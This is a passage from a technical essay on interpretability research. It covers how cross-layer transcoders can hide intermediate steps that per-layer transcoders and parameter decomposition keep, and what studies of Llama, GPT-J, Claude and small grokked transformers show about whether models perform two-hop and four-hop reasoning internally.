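The expression is true for the input (1, −1, −1, 1). Here a − b − 1 = 1, so e = 1, while f = ReLU(−3) = 0. In the other pair, g = 0 and h = 1. The second layer then gives i = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. Changing c to 1 gives the input (1, −1, 1, 1), for which the expression is false. Now c and d are equal, so g and h are both ReLU(−1) = 0. Since e is still 1, the second layer gives i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

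The two layers do different work, and the second needs the first layer's output. If a researcher blocks that output from reaching the second layer, i is 0 for every input.

### What the trained transcoder did

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. When they made it sparse enough, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. It used only eight features in the first layer. Four of these corresponded to the four true cases and wrote the final answer i as well as the intermediate values. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled values the first four had written. For the false input above, one feature might write e, h and i, while another detects that c equals d and subtracts h and i.

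An attribution graph built from this CLT would link a, b, c and d directly to i. The intermediate values e to h would look like by-products of the first layer that no later computation uses, so the two-step circuit would appear to have one step.

The researchers also trained per-layer transcoders (PLTs), which reproduced the outputs equally well. In the PLTs, the second layer's features read only e, f, g and h, and were active only when the expression was true, as in the real network. The researchers therefore couldn't tell from the accuracy of the outputs which substitute had the right steps.

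The shortcut is possible because a single layer can recognise each true case separately. For instance,

ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

is 1 for the input (1, −1, −1, 1) and 0 for the other 15. Four detectors like this one, added together, give the correct i every time.

### Why training favours the shortcut

A CLT's sparsity penalty uses the joint length of a feature's decoder vectors, so having a feature write to another layer raises the penalty less than activating a second feature there, and barely raises it if the first feature is already strong. Some CLTs have no such penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features, so writing to more layers doesn't count against sparsity at all.

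The training objective doesn't offset this, because it rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity but not computing i from e to h. If an early feature can predict what a later layer will write, training tends to favour using that feature over adding a second one at the later layer.

The number of detectors the shortcut needs grows exponentially with the number of input pairs. With n pairs instead of two, the two-step network needs 2n + 1 neurons, but a table with one detector for each true case needs 2ⁿ. For ten pairs, that is 21 against 1,024. Lange and colleagues accept that such tables may be impractical in larger problems, which would force a CLT to keep intermediate steps. But a CLT for a language model can have millions of features, and it only has to be accurate on the kinds of text in its training data. We should therefore expect shortcuts mainly for combinations that are common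 in that data.

### Signs of the same shift in language models

If early features take over work from later layers, a CLT should have more active features in early layers than PLTs do. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small. Their CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while PLTs trained in an otherwise matched way had similar numbers in every layer.

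Features don't always pile up in the first layer, though. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base that kept the 360 strongest features for each token across all layers. The number of active features peaked at about 14 in layer 16 and fell to 0.9 in the last layer. A CLT with an ordinary sparsity penalty peaked in the same layer. Features mostly went to the layers that were hardest to reconstruct, but layer 3 received nearly 14 even though early layers are easy, and the last layers received few even though most of them aren't easy. Zhuo and colleagues give the same explanation as Lange and colleagues, that early features can write to later layers with little extra penalty. This incentive seems to affect this model too, but much less.

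The second test used existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and several dozen prompts, some of them memorised texts and some ordinary sentences. All layers contributed about equally to the model's top prediction in the PLT graphs, while nearly all the contribution in the CLT graphs came from features in the first two layers.

Both results fit the theory, but a CLT that merged features correctly could also produce them. To represent a feature that arises in the first layer and persists or grows through the next ten, a CLT needs one early feature, while PLTs need up to eleven. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such a feature can look identical to a shortcut past the layers in between.

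### The software licence

Their most detailed case is a sentence from the MIT licence, which many programs include word for word. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The PLT graph had two important groups of late features at the word "or". One group raised the logits of all forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other was active on lists of present-tense verbs and favoured another verb in that form. If this graph is right, the model applies its general knowledge of grammar, and its memory of the licence adds a small correction.

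The CLT graph also had a feature for saying "sell" and another for the commas in this list of verbs. But these two features connected mainly to features in the first two layers, which responded to particular tokens or were active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list group. Judging by this graph alone, the model would seem to have memorised the sentence.

To check that the verb-list features were real, the researchers had a language model write 20 texts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without them. The features were active where expected in 11 of the texts with lists and in none of the texts without them. Pushing against these features changed the prediction in the MIT licence from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in a licence they had made up. This is good evidence that the features represent something general that can influence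 the output. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on them to predict "sell", since pushing along almost any direction that separates the two verb forms could have the same effect.

The study was a one-week research sprint, and nobody knows the true steps in Gemma or GPT-2. Lange and colleagues say the model might really look up the licence, in which case the CLT would be right and the intermediate structure in the PLTs would not exist in the model. They still describe their evidence from language models as preliminary.

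### Objections and answers

One reader replied that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested giving the toy network inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange and colleagues agreed that a faithful substitute should behave like the original on new data, but they consider faithfulness the stronger requirement. For example, two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, and a description of how one works would still be wrong about the other.

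The reader's test can be done by hand for the version with four detectors. Let a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0. In the original network, e = ReLU(3 − 1) = 2 and the other first-layer neurons are 0, so i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. None of the detectors receives more than 3 − 3 = 0, so their sum is 0. The shortcut therefore matches the network on all 16 training inputs but not on this one. The trained CLT has somewhat different weights and could give another answer, but nothing in its training would make it match the network here.

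Another objection was that a single MLP layer could compute the whole function, so it might not matter that the network used two. Lange and colleagues answered that the original circuit has two steps and that a CLT is meant to show how the original works. The same reader thought the licence case might show only that one CLT had missed one middle-layer feature. The researchers replied that the training objective encourages CLTs to miss such features, and said they were working on more cases.

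The toy network proves that the failure can happen, and the penalty gives a plausible reason to expect it elsewhere. But one licence can't show how common it is. CLTs also did badly on memorised sequences, which the researchers couldn't explain. If CLTs tend to turn computations into lookup tables, those sequences should have been the easiest texts for them.

### Per-layer transcoders can mislead too

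The comparison with PLTs would settle more if PLTs were reliable. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example in which a transcoder for a single layer learns a mechanism that the layer doesn't have. The layer computes the absolute value of each entry of its input, using two neurons per entry:

|x_j| = ReLU(x_j) + ReLU(−x_j)

The transcoder recovered these neurons almost exactly when it was trained on varied inputs. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in 5% of the training data, and the transcoder developed a feature just for p. The real layer processes p like any other input, but this feature lets the transcoder handle p with one active feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

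Suppose this feature is ReLU(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 − 2) and it writes its value to the first three outputs. For p it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If x_1 drops to 0.9, it gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), but the real layer gives (0.9, 1, 1), so the feature responds incorrectly to changes in the input even though its output at p is right.

Olah therefore tried adding a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, the matrices that describe those responses:

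‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

In the toy problem, this removed the false feature, although some of the other features remained slightly inaccurate. He presents the work as very preliminary and doesn't think the match should be perfect in a real model, because superposition adds small, irrelevant responses to the true Jacobian.

Real transcoders match the MLP's Jacobian poorly. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. The features that resembled single neurons reached about 0.3 by themselves, while all the others together reached about 0.05. The PLT account would be more credible if the verb-list features in the licence case resembled single neurons, which is worth checking.

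Olah argues that a PLT's mechanism can differ from the model's only to a limited extent, because the PLT has to predict each layer's output from that layer's own input in one non-linear step. A CLT has more freedom, since it can predict the second layer's output from the first layer's input. But a PLT can also skip a step. In the XOR network, the stream still contains a, b, c and d when it reaches the second layer. A PLT feature there could read those four values, as the detectors do, and ignore e to h. Sparsity wouldn't prevent this, because either version needs only one active feature for a true input.

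### How far CLT features write

Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured how much CLT features write to later layers. Let N_m be the length of a feature's decoder vector for layer m. For a feature that reads at layer l, they calculated

(N_(l+1)² + … + N_L²) / (N_l² + N_(l+1)² + … + N_L²)

The score is 0 if the feature writes only to its own layer and 0.75 if it writes equally to its own layer and three later ones. In open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features that didn't resemble a neuron generally scored above 0.8. In late layers, a distinct group of neuron-like features scored around 0.5. The more closely a feature matched a neuron, the less it wrote downstream, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model.

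Shabalin and Piotrowski cautiously suggest that the cross-layer connections may not be faithful to the model. But we would see the same pattern if some features were really computed jointly by several layers, because no single neuron would match such a feature and its output would be spread over many layers. Researchers can use the measurement to choose which features to check, but not to determine which of them are shortcuts.

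### Possible fixes

Lange and colleagues think the most promising change is to base the penalty on the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of their joint length. The penalty for writing to ten layers would then be ten times the penalty for writing to one. They hadn't trained a CLT this way, but another researcher who had, on Qwen 3 models, replied that it made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers.

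A second option is to let each feature write only to a few nearby layers. This should prevent long jumps, but not short ones like the one in the XOR network, which has only two layers. Training would also take much less compute, because a window of five layers would cut the number of decoder matrices for an 80-layer model from 3,240 to about 400.

Researchers could also force every layer to have active features, but a layer that does little might then get meaningless ones. As a comparison for their own CLT, Zhuo and colleagues trained one with exactly ten active features in each layer. It had a replacement score of 0.577, while the CLT that could place its features freely scored 0.617. The higher score doesn't mean the free version is more faithful, because the score also rises when a CLT shortens a path by leaving out a step. No one has yet shown that any of these changes restores missing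 steps in a language model.

### When merging layers is right

When several layers contribute to the same result without needing each other's output, a CLT can recover a step that layer-by-layer analysis obscures. In the example where one neuron responds to Dallas and jazz, and another neuron one layer later responds to Dallas and chess, neither layer's output alone identifies Dallas. A single CLT feature that writes to both layers correctly represents this as one step, whereas PLTs would split it in two.

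The cross-layer transcoder replaces the model's steps with something else when a later layer turns an intermediate result into something new and, on the training data, the final result can be predicted from the earlier state. Amplification is an intermediate case, because the merged feature still represents the right thing but the graph no longer shows that the later layers depended on the first.

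The CLT graph looks much the same in all three cases, so researchers have to experiment on the original model. Lange and colleagues recommend blocking the connection between the two layers. A feature that the layers compute jointly should survive, while the result of a two-step circuit should disappear. But an amplified feature would also weaken or disappear. They also suggest comparing directions, since an intermediate result that points in a very different direction from the final one is probably a separate feature. This isn't conclusive either, because a single feature's direction can drift considerably from layer to layer.

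Comparing the inputs on which the two features are active helps identify a skipped step. In the XOR network, e is 1 for both inputs worked through above, but i is 1 only for the first. A feature that later layers only amplify or re-encode would be active on the same inputs throughout. If the later layer depends on the earlier one's output and produces a feature active on different inputs, a CLT graph that joins them into one link has left out a real step.

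Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from the feature being present in the activations to the feature explaining the computation. When a CLT feature reconstructs several layers well, that supports only a claim near the bottom of the scale. To support a stronger claim, researchers have to change the feature in the model and measure what happens.

### Splitting the weights instead

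Parameter decomposition avoids the substitute network altogether by splitting up the model's own weights. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the reasoning behind it is that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, researchers should look for them there. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

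W ≈ u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + u_3 v_3ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, u. A remainder term makes the sum exact. The goal of training is to find pieces such that only a few matter for any one input, and removing any combination of the others leaves the model's output nearly unchanged. Some removals in training are adversarial, meaning an optimiser picks the ones that damage the output most.

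In the XOR network, this method couldn't move the second layer's work into the first. The pieces have to add up to the network's real weights, and removing the weights of neuron i would change the answer for every true input. A successful decomposition would therefore keep both steps.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The resulting decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 on average mattered at each token. Keeping only the important pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02. At the same sparsity, the decomposition gave better predictions than PLTs and CLTs when each method had its usual training objective, but not when the researchers matched the objectives.

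The pieces passed the adversarial test only when the search for harmful removals was short. The difference from the model's normal output, measured by KL divergence (0 for identical predictions), was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Some supposedly unimportant pieces therefore matter a great deal when certain combinations of them are removed, although the researchers doubt that a good decomposition should withstand every such attack.

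To find a mechanism that spans several layers, researchers still have to group pieces from different weight matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to do this but seldom used it, because most of the pieces were interpretable on their own. So by decomposing language models' weights, researchers have so far learned more about what individual pieces do than about which layers share a step.

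## Two-step questions, where the second step needs the first

Questions that chain two facts give a more direct test of order, because researchers know in advance what the second step would need. The answer to the Dallas question is r_2(r_1(Dallas)), where r_1 gives the state that contains a city and r_2 gives the capital of a state. A model can't look up the capital of a state it hasn't identified, so if it does both lookups, it has to identify Texas first. In 36 + 59, by contrast, it can work on the last digit and the rough size of the sum at the same time.

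Researchers call each lookup a hop and the answer that links two hops, here Texas, the bridge entity. A chain of hops follows the rule

e_(i+1) = F_i(e_i, r_i)

where e_1 is Dallas, e_2 is Texas, e_3 is Austin, and F_i is whatever the model does to carry out hop i. A stronger claim is that each F_i has its own band of layers, with the band for the first hop below the band for the second. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), which tests this claim on chains of two to four hops, calls it the hop-aligned circuit hypothesis.

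If one band of layers did all the first hops and another did all the second hops, the model would have to store some facts in both. For example, "The capital of Texas is Austin" is the second fact in the Dallas question but the first in a question about the mayor of the capital of Texas.

### Right answers without the bridge entity

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without going through both hops, for example by using the memorised shortcut from Dallas to "Austin".

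A model might also combine two loose associations. Suppose "Dallas" adds 1 to the scores of Austin and Houston, and "capital" adds 1 to the scores of Austin and Sacramento. Austin gets the highest score, 2, even though the model never represented Texas. Neither contribution depends on the other, so the layers that make them could run in either order.

A third possibility is that the model retrieves the capitals of many states while it is still working out which state Dallas is in. It would then have to identify Texas before choosing among those capitals, but not before retrieving them.

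To show that a model answers in two steps, researchers therefore need evidence that it represents the bridge entity and that a later operation uses that representation.

### What a fixed number of layers allows

If a transformer follows a chain one hop at a time, it will run out of layers on a long enough chain. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a general version of this limit in 2023. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve in a fixed number of steps, however long the input. Most theorists believe that such circuits can't solve some sequential problems, but nobody has proved it.

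Yet a chain of k hops doesn't always need k layers. Suppose the prompt lists links such as "A leads to B" and "B leads to C", and each position already holds the item one link ahead. In the next layer, every position can attend to the place it points to and copy the pointer it finds there, which gives it the item two links ahead. Another layer gives four links, and another gives eight. The number of copying rounds is therefore about

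log_2 k

so eight hops take three rounds. In 2024, Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky proved that transformers can solve a k-hop task of this kind with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of k. They also showed that, if a common conjecture about parallel computing holds, the number can't grow much more slowly unless the model is very wide.

This method works because every link is in the prompt, so all the positions can look up their links at once. The Dallas prompt doesn't mention Texas, so it has no position where the model could look up Austin in advance. If the facts are in the weights and the model has no shortcut, it has to do one lookup after the other. But two lookups need only a few of a large model's layers, so the theory gives no reason to expect failure on two-hop questions. The theory limits how many operations can follow one another, but it doesn't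 determine which layers perform them.

### Looking for both hops in Llama 2

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested the two hops separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

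For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" to measure the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the prompt so that it no longer described him, either by replacing "Superstition" with another song, such as "Thriller" (an entity substitution), or by replacing "the singer" with a phrase like "a plagiarist" (a relation substitution). If the model had identified the singer, that token should have a higher probability with the original prompt than with the altered one.

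In the 7B model, this happened for up to 71% of prompts with entity substitution and 63% with relation substitution, against 50% by chance. The best layer in the 70B model gave 78% and 76%. But the 71% peak came from the last of the 7B model's 32 layers, and no later layer could move that layer's output from an earlier position to the end of the prompt. The peak may simply reflect that the logit lens works better near the output. The peak for relation substitution, at layer 20, is better evidence that the bridge entity was available in time for the second step.

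For the second hop, the researchers nudged the residual stream in the direction that most increased the probability of Stevie Wonder. They then checked whether the output moved closer to what the model predicts after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did for up to 64% of prompts in the 7B model and 61% in the 70B model. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

Finally, they counted the prompts that passed both tests. The share in the 7B model peaked at 0.46 with entity substitution and 0.38 with relation substitution, compared with 0.25 by chance. These figures add little to the separate ones, because

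0.71 × 0.64 ≈ 0.45 and 0.63 × 0.64 ≈ 0.40

which is roughly what we would expect if passing one test had nothing to do with passing the other. The calculation is approximate because the peaks come from different layers.

The evidence was much stronger for some kinds of question than for others. In the 70B model, more than 64% of prompts passed both tests for 12 of the 52 question types (23%), the highest share of any model. The researchers chose the 64% threshold because it equals an 80% success rate on each hop (0.8²). For questions about the national anthem of the country led by a named president, the peak share was between 66% and 82% in every model and with both substitutions. A model may therefore use a two-step route often for one kind of question and rarely for another.

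Yang and colleagues say their figures could be too low, because they followed both hops through one layer at a time and would partly miss a route spread over several layers. The tests also can't locate the second hop, because a nudge at layer 15 can affect every later layer, and any of those might retrieve the mother's name.

### When the first hop finishes too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the depth at which each hop happens in six models. Their questions included "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which leads through John Lennon to Yoko Ono. To rule out shortcuts, they dropped a question like this one if the model still answered it correctly without the song title or without the word "performer".

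This filter catches lucky guesses and simple associations, but not memorised answers that depend on the whole question. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use a stricter test that excludes questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

Biran and colleagues read the residual stream with a method called Patchscopes. They copied a state from the two-hop prompt into a different prompt, and the model then named and described the entity that the state represented. If the model described John Lennon, they concluded that the original state represented him. The table shows the average layer at which each entity first appeared, for questions the models answered correctly.

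| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity, at the end of the first hop | Bridge entity, at the last token | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

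In every model, the bridge entity (such as John Lennon) appeared at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") before the answer appeared at the last token, as we would expect from two steps. But at the last token itself, the answer appeared earlier on average than the bridge entity in three of the six models. The averages cover different sets of questions, because Patchscopes often found one entity and missed the other, so they don't prove that the order was reversed on any single question. They are still hard to explain if the model always retrieves the bridge entity and then the answer at the last token.

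The researchers also blocked attention from "Imagine" to the last token, seven layers at a time, because earlier work had found this kind of transfer spread over several layers. Using this test and two others together, they found signs of a transfer in 78–97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

Some questions were answered incorrectly even though the model could recall both facts separately. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 11.9 on average for these questions, compared with 8.9 for the correctly answered ones, while the first sign of transfer came earlier, at layer 7.5 instead of 10.2. The information may have left the first position before the bridge entity was available there. However, the researchers used a looser criterion for the failed questions, counting any change in the generated text as a sign of transfer, which could make the transfer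 seem earlier than it was.

Biran and colleagues suspected that later layers lack some of the facts stored in earlier ones, so that a model that finishes the first step too late can't do the second. They tested this by *back-patching*. They recorded the state at a later layer, ran the same prompt again and copied the state into an earlier layer at the same position. The earlier layers could then work on a state that already contained the result of the first step. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

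In these percentages, a question counts as repaired if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 combinations, so some repairs might be luck. It would help to know how many failures the same number of random changes would repair. Even a real repair could have more than one cause, because back-patching gives the model extra layers to work with as well as access to the facts in the early layers.

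The first hop usually finishes at a lower layer than the second, which fits a two-step order. But the results don't show that the hops occupy separate ranges of layers, because the average depths are close together in some models and each average combines questions whose hops may finish at very different layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites Biran and colleagues and a later study as evidence that higher layers often fail to use a bridge entity that the model has correctly retrieved.

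### A small transformer trained on invented facts

Researchers can control for shortcuts much better if they choose all the facts themselves. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each. The training data contained all of these facts individually, plus many two-hop facts that each chained two of them together. They built the two-hop facts from only 95% of the individual facts, so the model never saw the other 5% in a chain.

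They tested the model on two kinds of new chain. Familiar chains joined facts from the 95%, in combinations left out of the training data. Unfamiliar chains joined facts from the 5%.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its accuracy on familiar chains had never exceeded 9.2%. The researchers kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on those chains rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as *grokking*. Accuracy on unfamiliar chains stayed at zero even after two million steps.

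The prompt had one token each for the first entity, the first relation and the second relation. In the fully trained model, the lower layers retrieved the bridge entity and placed it at the first relation's position by layer 5. They also kept the second relation available at its own position. The layers above layer 5 then used both to find the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested the links in this circuit with activation patching, replacing its states with those from runs that had a different first or second relation. When the model had only just fitted its training data, changing the state that held the bridge entity had very little effect on the answer, but the effect grew strongly during later training. They could read the bridge entity from that state with the logit lens throughout, so early on the model seems to have retrieved the bridge entity while still answering mostly from memory.

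The researchers explain the change by how much the model has to store. In one version, it trained on nine times as many two-hop facts as there were single facts in the 95%, or about 342,000. Memorising these along with all 40,000 single facts would mean storing about 382,000 facts. The two-step circuit needs at most two copies of the single facts, one in the lower layers and one in the upper. Training included weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay made the change happen sooner.

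Storing two copies also explains the failures. The upper layers hold only facts that were useful as a second hop in training, which excludes every fact from the 5%. On unfamiliar chains, layer 5 still contained the correct bridge entity and second relation, but the layers above it didn't contain the fact needed for the second hop.

To test this explanation, the researchers made the last four layers share their weights with the first four, so that any fact stored in the lower half was also available in the upper half. The model then began to solve unfamiliar chains, though it learned them much more slowly than familiar ones.

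In a second task, the model had to compare two entities, for example by age. This also takes two facts, but neither lookup depends on the result of the other. The model retrieved both facts in the lower layers, each at its own position, and compared them in the upper layers. Because it needed only one copy of each fact, it also succeeded when the facts were unfamiliar. The two tasks differ in other ways, but this is good evidence that the dependence between lookups affects where a trained model performs them.

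Of the studies here, this one comes closest to supporting the hop-aligned hypothesis, because it finds two bands of layers that meet at layer 5. But each band contains several layers, and the circuit doesn't divide the work among them. The model also learned only these facts, so it had no other use for its layers. In the version with shared weights, as in a looped model, the same weights can serve both hops.

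A later study, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), suggests that grokking matters less than it seemed. In transformers that share weights between layers, it found that a model followed the same reasoning path on familiar data before and after grokking. It concludes that a model can grok without reasoning through the two-step circuit, and can acquire the circuit without grokking. Late success on new chains therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has begun to work in two steps.

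### Changing Texas to California

Unlike these studies, Lindsey and colleagues looked inside a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the Dallas prompt. Their attribution graph had a path from Dallas features to Texas features and then to features for saying "Austin". Another path led from the word "capital" to features for saying the name of a capital, and the two paths met at "Austin".

The researchers then suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and the "say Austin" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. So identifying Texas and determining that the answer should be a capital can happen in any order, but the step that combines them must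 come after both.

The most direct test was to swap the intermediate result. To identify the features for California, the researchers ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Then, in the original prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a model that relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin should not have changed its answer in this way. They made similar swaps with places that weren't US states, though some of these needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.

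The graph also had direct positive links from Dallas features to "Austin" features, which look like the memorised shortcut. They may be that shortcut, but the graph came from a cross-layer transcoder, which can turn two real steps into one link. The path through Texas is more credible because the method found it even though the transcoder's training somewhat favours skipping intermediate steps. Experiments on the original model also support that path.

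The swap shows that the model can use its representation of the state to choose a capital. It doesn't measure how much of the ordinary answer comes through Texas and how much comes directly from Dallas, because the researchers changed the features by much more than switching them off would. It also doesn't show whether layers mark stages, because the features in each group can belong to many layers. The result comes from a single prompt, chosen from the roughly one in four for which the researchers found their graphs satisfying.

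### Recent models without written reasoning

Later tests mostly measure how often models get two-hop questions right when they have to answer immediately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so that they couldn't have memorised the answers to questions combining those facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real.

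The need for two copies might explain this. A real fact appears in many contexts during the model's original training, sometimes as the second part of a chain, so it may be available at several depths. Fine-tuning on an isolated statement might store an invented fact at only one depth, which could be too late for a first hop or too early for a second. This is a guess, since the accuracy scores don't show where either fact is stored.

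*Physics of Language Models* (2026) puts all the facts in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to have stored them. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, matches each of three other people to one of them born in the same year, and asks when one of these other people was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. None of the models trained for the paper did reliably better, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. Changing the wording, the answer format or the architecture didn't help.

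The models probably failed because ordinary text had not yet trained them to use the result of one lookup as the input to the next. The later layers can't have lacked the right facts, since attention can find every fact in the prompt, and the models probably had enough layers, because two lookups take very little depth. The first signs of chaining lookups appear at the study's largest scale, so the result describes models of a certain size and training and isn't a limit on transformers in general.

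The strongest models now do much better than this. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, answers many multi-hop questions without writing out any reasoning. It does much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, though it still fails on some kinds of multi-hop question. But a high score can't show whether a model found the bridge entity on the way to its answer, and researchers outside OpenAI can't check because they don't have access to Astra's weights.

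## Longer chains, where the answer can appear before the steps

Researchers can look for bridge entities in open models, and longer chains make the test more demanding. If a model works through a four-hop question one hop at a time, at increasing depth, all three bridge entities should appear before the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* reports that in Llama 3 8B, the answer to a four-hop question first became readable at layer 4.24 on average, earlier than the first bridge entity, at layer 5.61. The researchers call this pattern layer-order inversion and argue that it contradicts the hop-aligned hypothesis.

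### Questions with up to four hops

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, wrote the questions for another purpose, to test whether changing one fact in a model also changes the answers that follow from it. They chained facts from the database Wikidata, using 37 kinds of relation and entities that many Wikipedia articles link to. They kept a chain only if the language model GPT-J could recall every fact in it, and then had ChatGPT phrase three questions about it. One chain is

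WALL-E → Andrew Stanton → Pixar → Emeryville

where the links are creator, employer and headquarters. One of its phrasings is "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?"

*Layer-Order Inversion* tests GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on these questions. Its main analysis covers only the questions where the model got both the whole question and every separate fact right, 408 for GPT-J and 1,214 for Llama 3.

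### Making the model describe its own states

To find the entities, the researchers used Patchscopes, the method that Biran and colleagues had applied to two-hop questions. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a general way to put a model's internal states into words. A researcher copies a state over a placeholder in a second prompt and reads the model's continuation as a description of that state. The logit lens is a special case in which the state goes straight to the last layer.

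Here the second prompt gave short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by the placeholder. Pixar counted as decodable if the model then mentioned it. The researchers applied this test to the last token of the subject (WALL-E) and the last token of the question, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity was decodable. Because shallow states often produce random text, they repeated the analysis using only the 10% of each question's outputs that most resembled the question. The table gives the average layers for both analyses.

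| Model | Hops | Questions | First bridge entity, at the subject | Answer, at the last token | First bridge entity, filtered | Answer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.91 | 9.52 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.41 | 6.54 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 4.58 | 11.57 |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 5.43 | 11.53 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 4.67 | 7.44 |
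| Llama 3 | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.88 | 5.10 |

On two-hop questions, the answer appeared well after the bridge entity in both models, which may be why earlier studies found the expected order. The answer appeared before the first bridge entity only in Llama 3, on four-hop questions. GPT-J's averages don't show this at any chain length, though only 42 of its questions had four hops.

When Llama 3 was given four-hop questions, the whole chain appeared in reverse order at the last token. The answer appeared first, then the third bridge entity at layer 6.08, the second at layer 13.18 and the first at layer 19.43.

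### Broad recall and late selection

To explain this, *Layer-Order Inversion* proposes a *probabilistic recall-and-extract* account, in which MLPs in shallow layers recall many facts at once and attention in deeper layers then selects those relevant to the answer. Recall happens both vertically, as successive layers at one position add facts about WALL-E and related things, and horizontally, from token to token. By the end of the question the model has processed "city", "headquarters" and "WALL-E", and together these words might trigger recall of Emeryville before the model has identified Stanton or Pixar.

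The researchers write the probability of the answer as a sum over routes, which in simplified form is

P(answer) ≈ P(hops) · P(answer | hops) + P(direct) · P(answer | direct) + other routes

The first route passes through every bridge entity, while the second, direct route skips them. On this account, the orderly pattern in two-hop studies reflects the most probable route, and a shortcut occurs when direct recall determines the answer. The formula would fit almost any behaviour, so the account depends on evidence that the direct route matters more in longer chains.

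The evidence for late selection is fairly good. The answer became much easier to decode at the last token in deeper layers. Disturbing attention there lowered the probability of the right answer, with a larger drop in longer chains.

### How far to trust an early reading

Readings from early layers can be misleading. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues decoded the last word of "Alexander the Great", the early layers gave "Great Britain" and then "the Great Depression", before later layers gave Alexander. If the answer to a question happened to be Great Britain, the first reading would be counted as a correct answer at an early layer.

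Taking the earliest success makes this worse, because one lucky hit is enough. The researchers ran Patchscopes three times for each question. Suppose that a shallow state gives the right name by chance 2% of the time, and that a hit in any run counts. Over the first five layers, the share of questions with at least one false hit would be

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%

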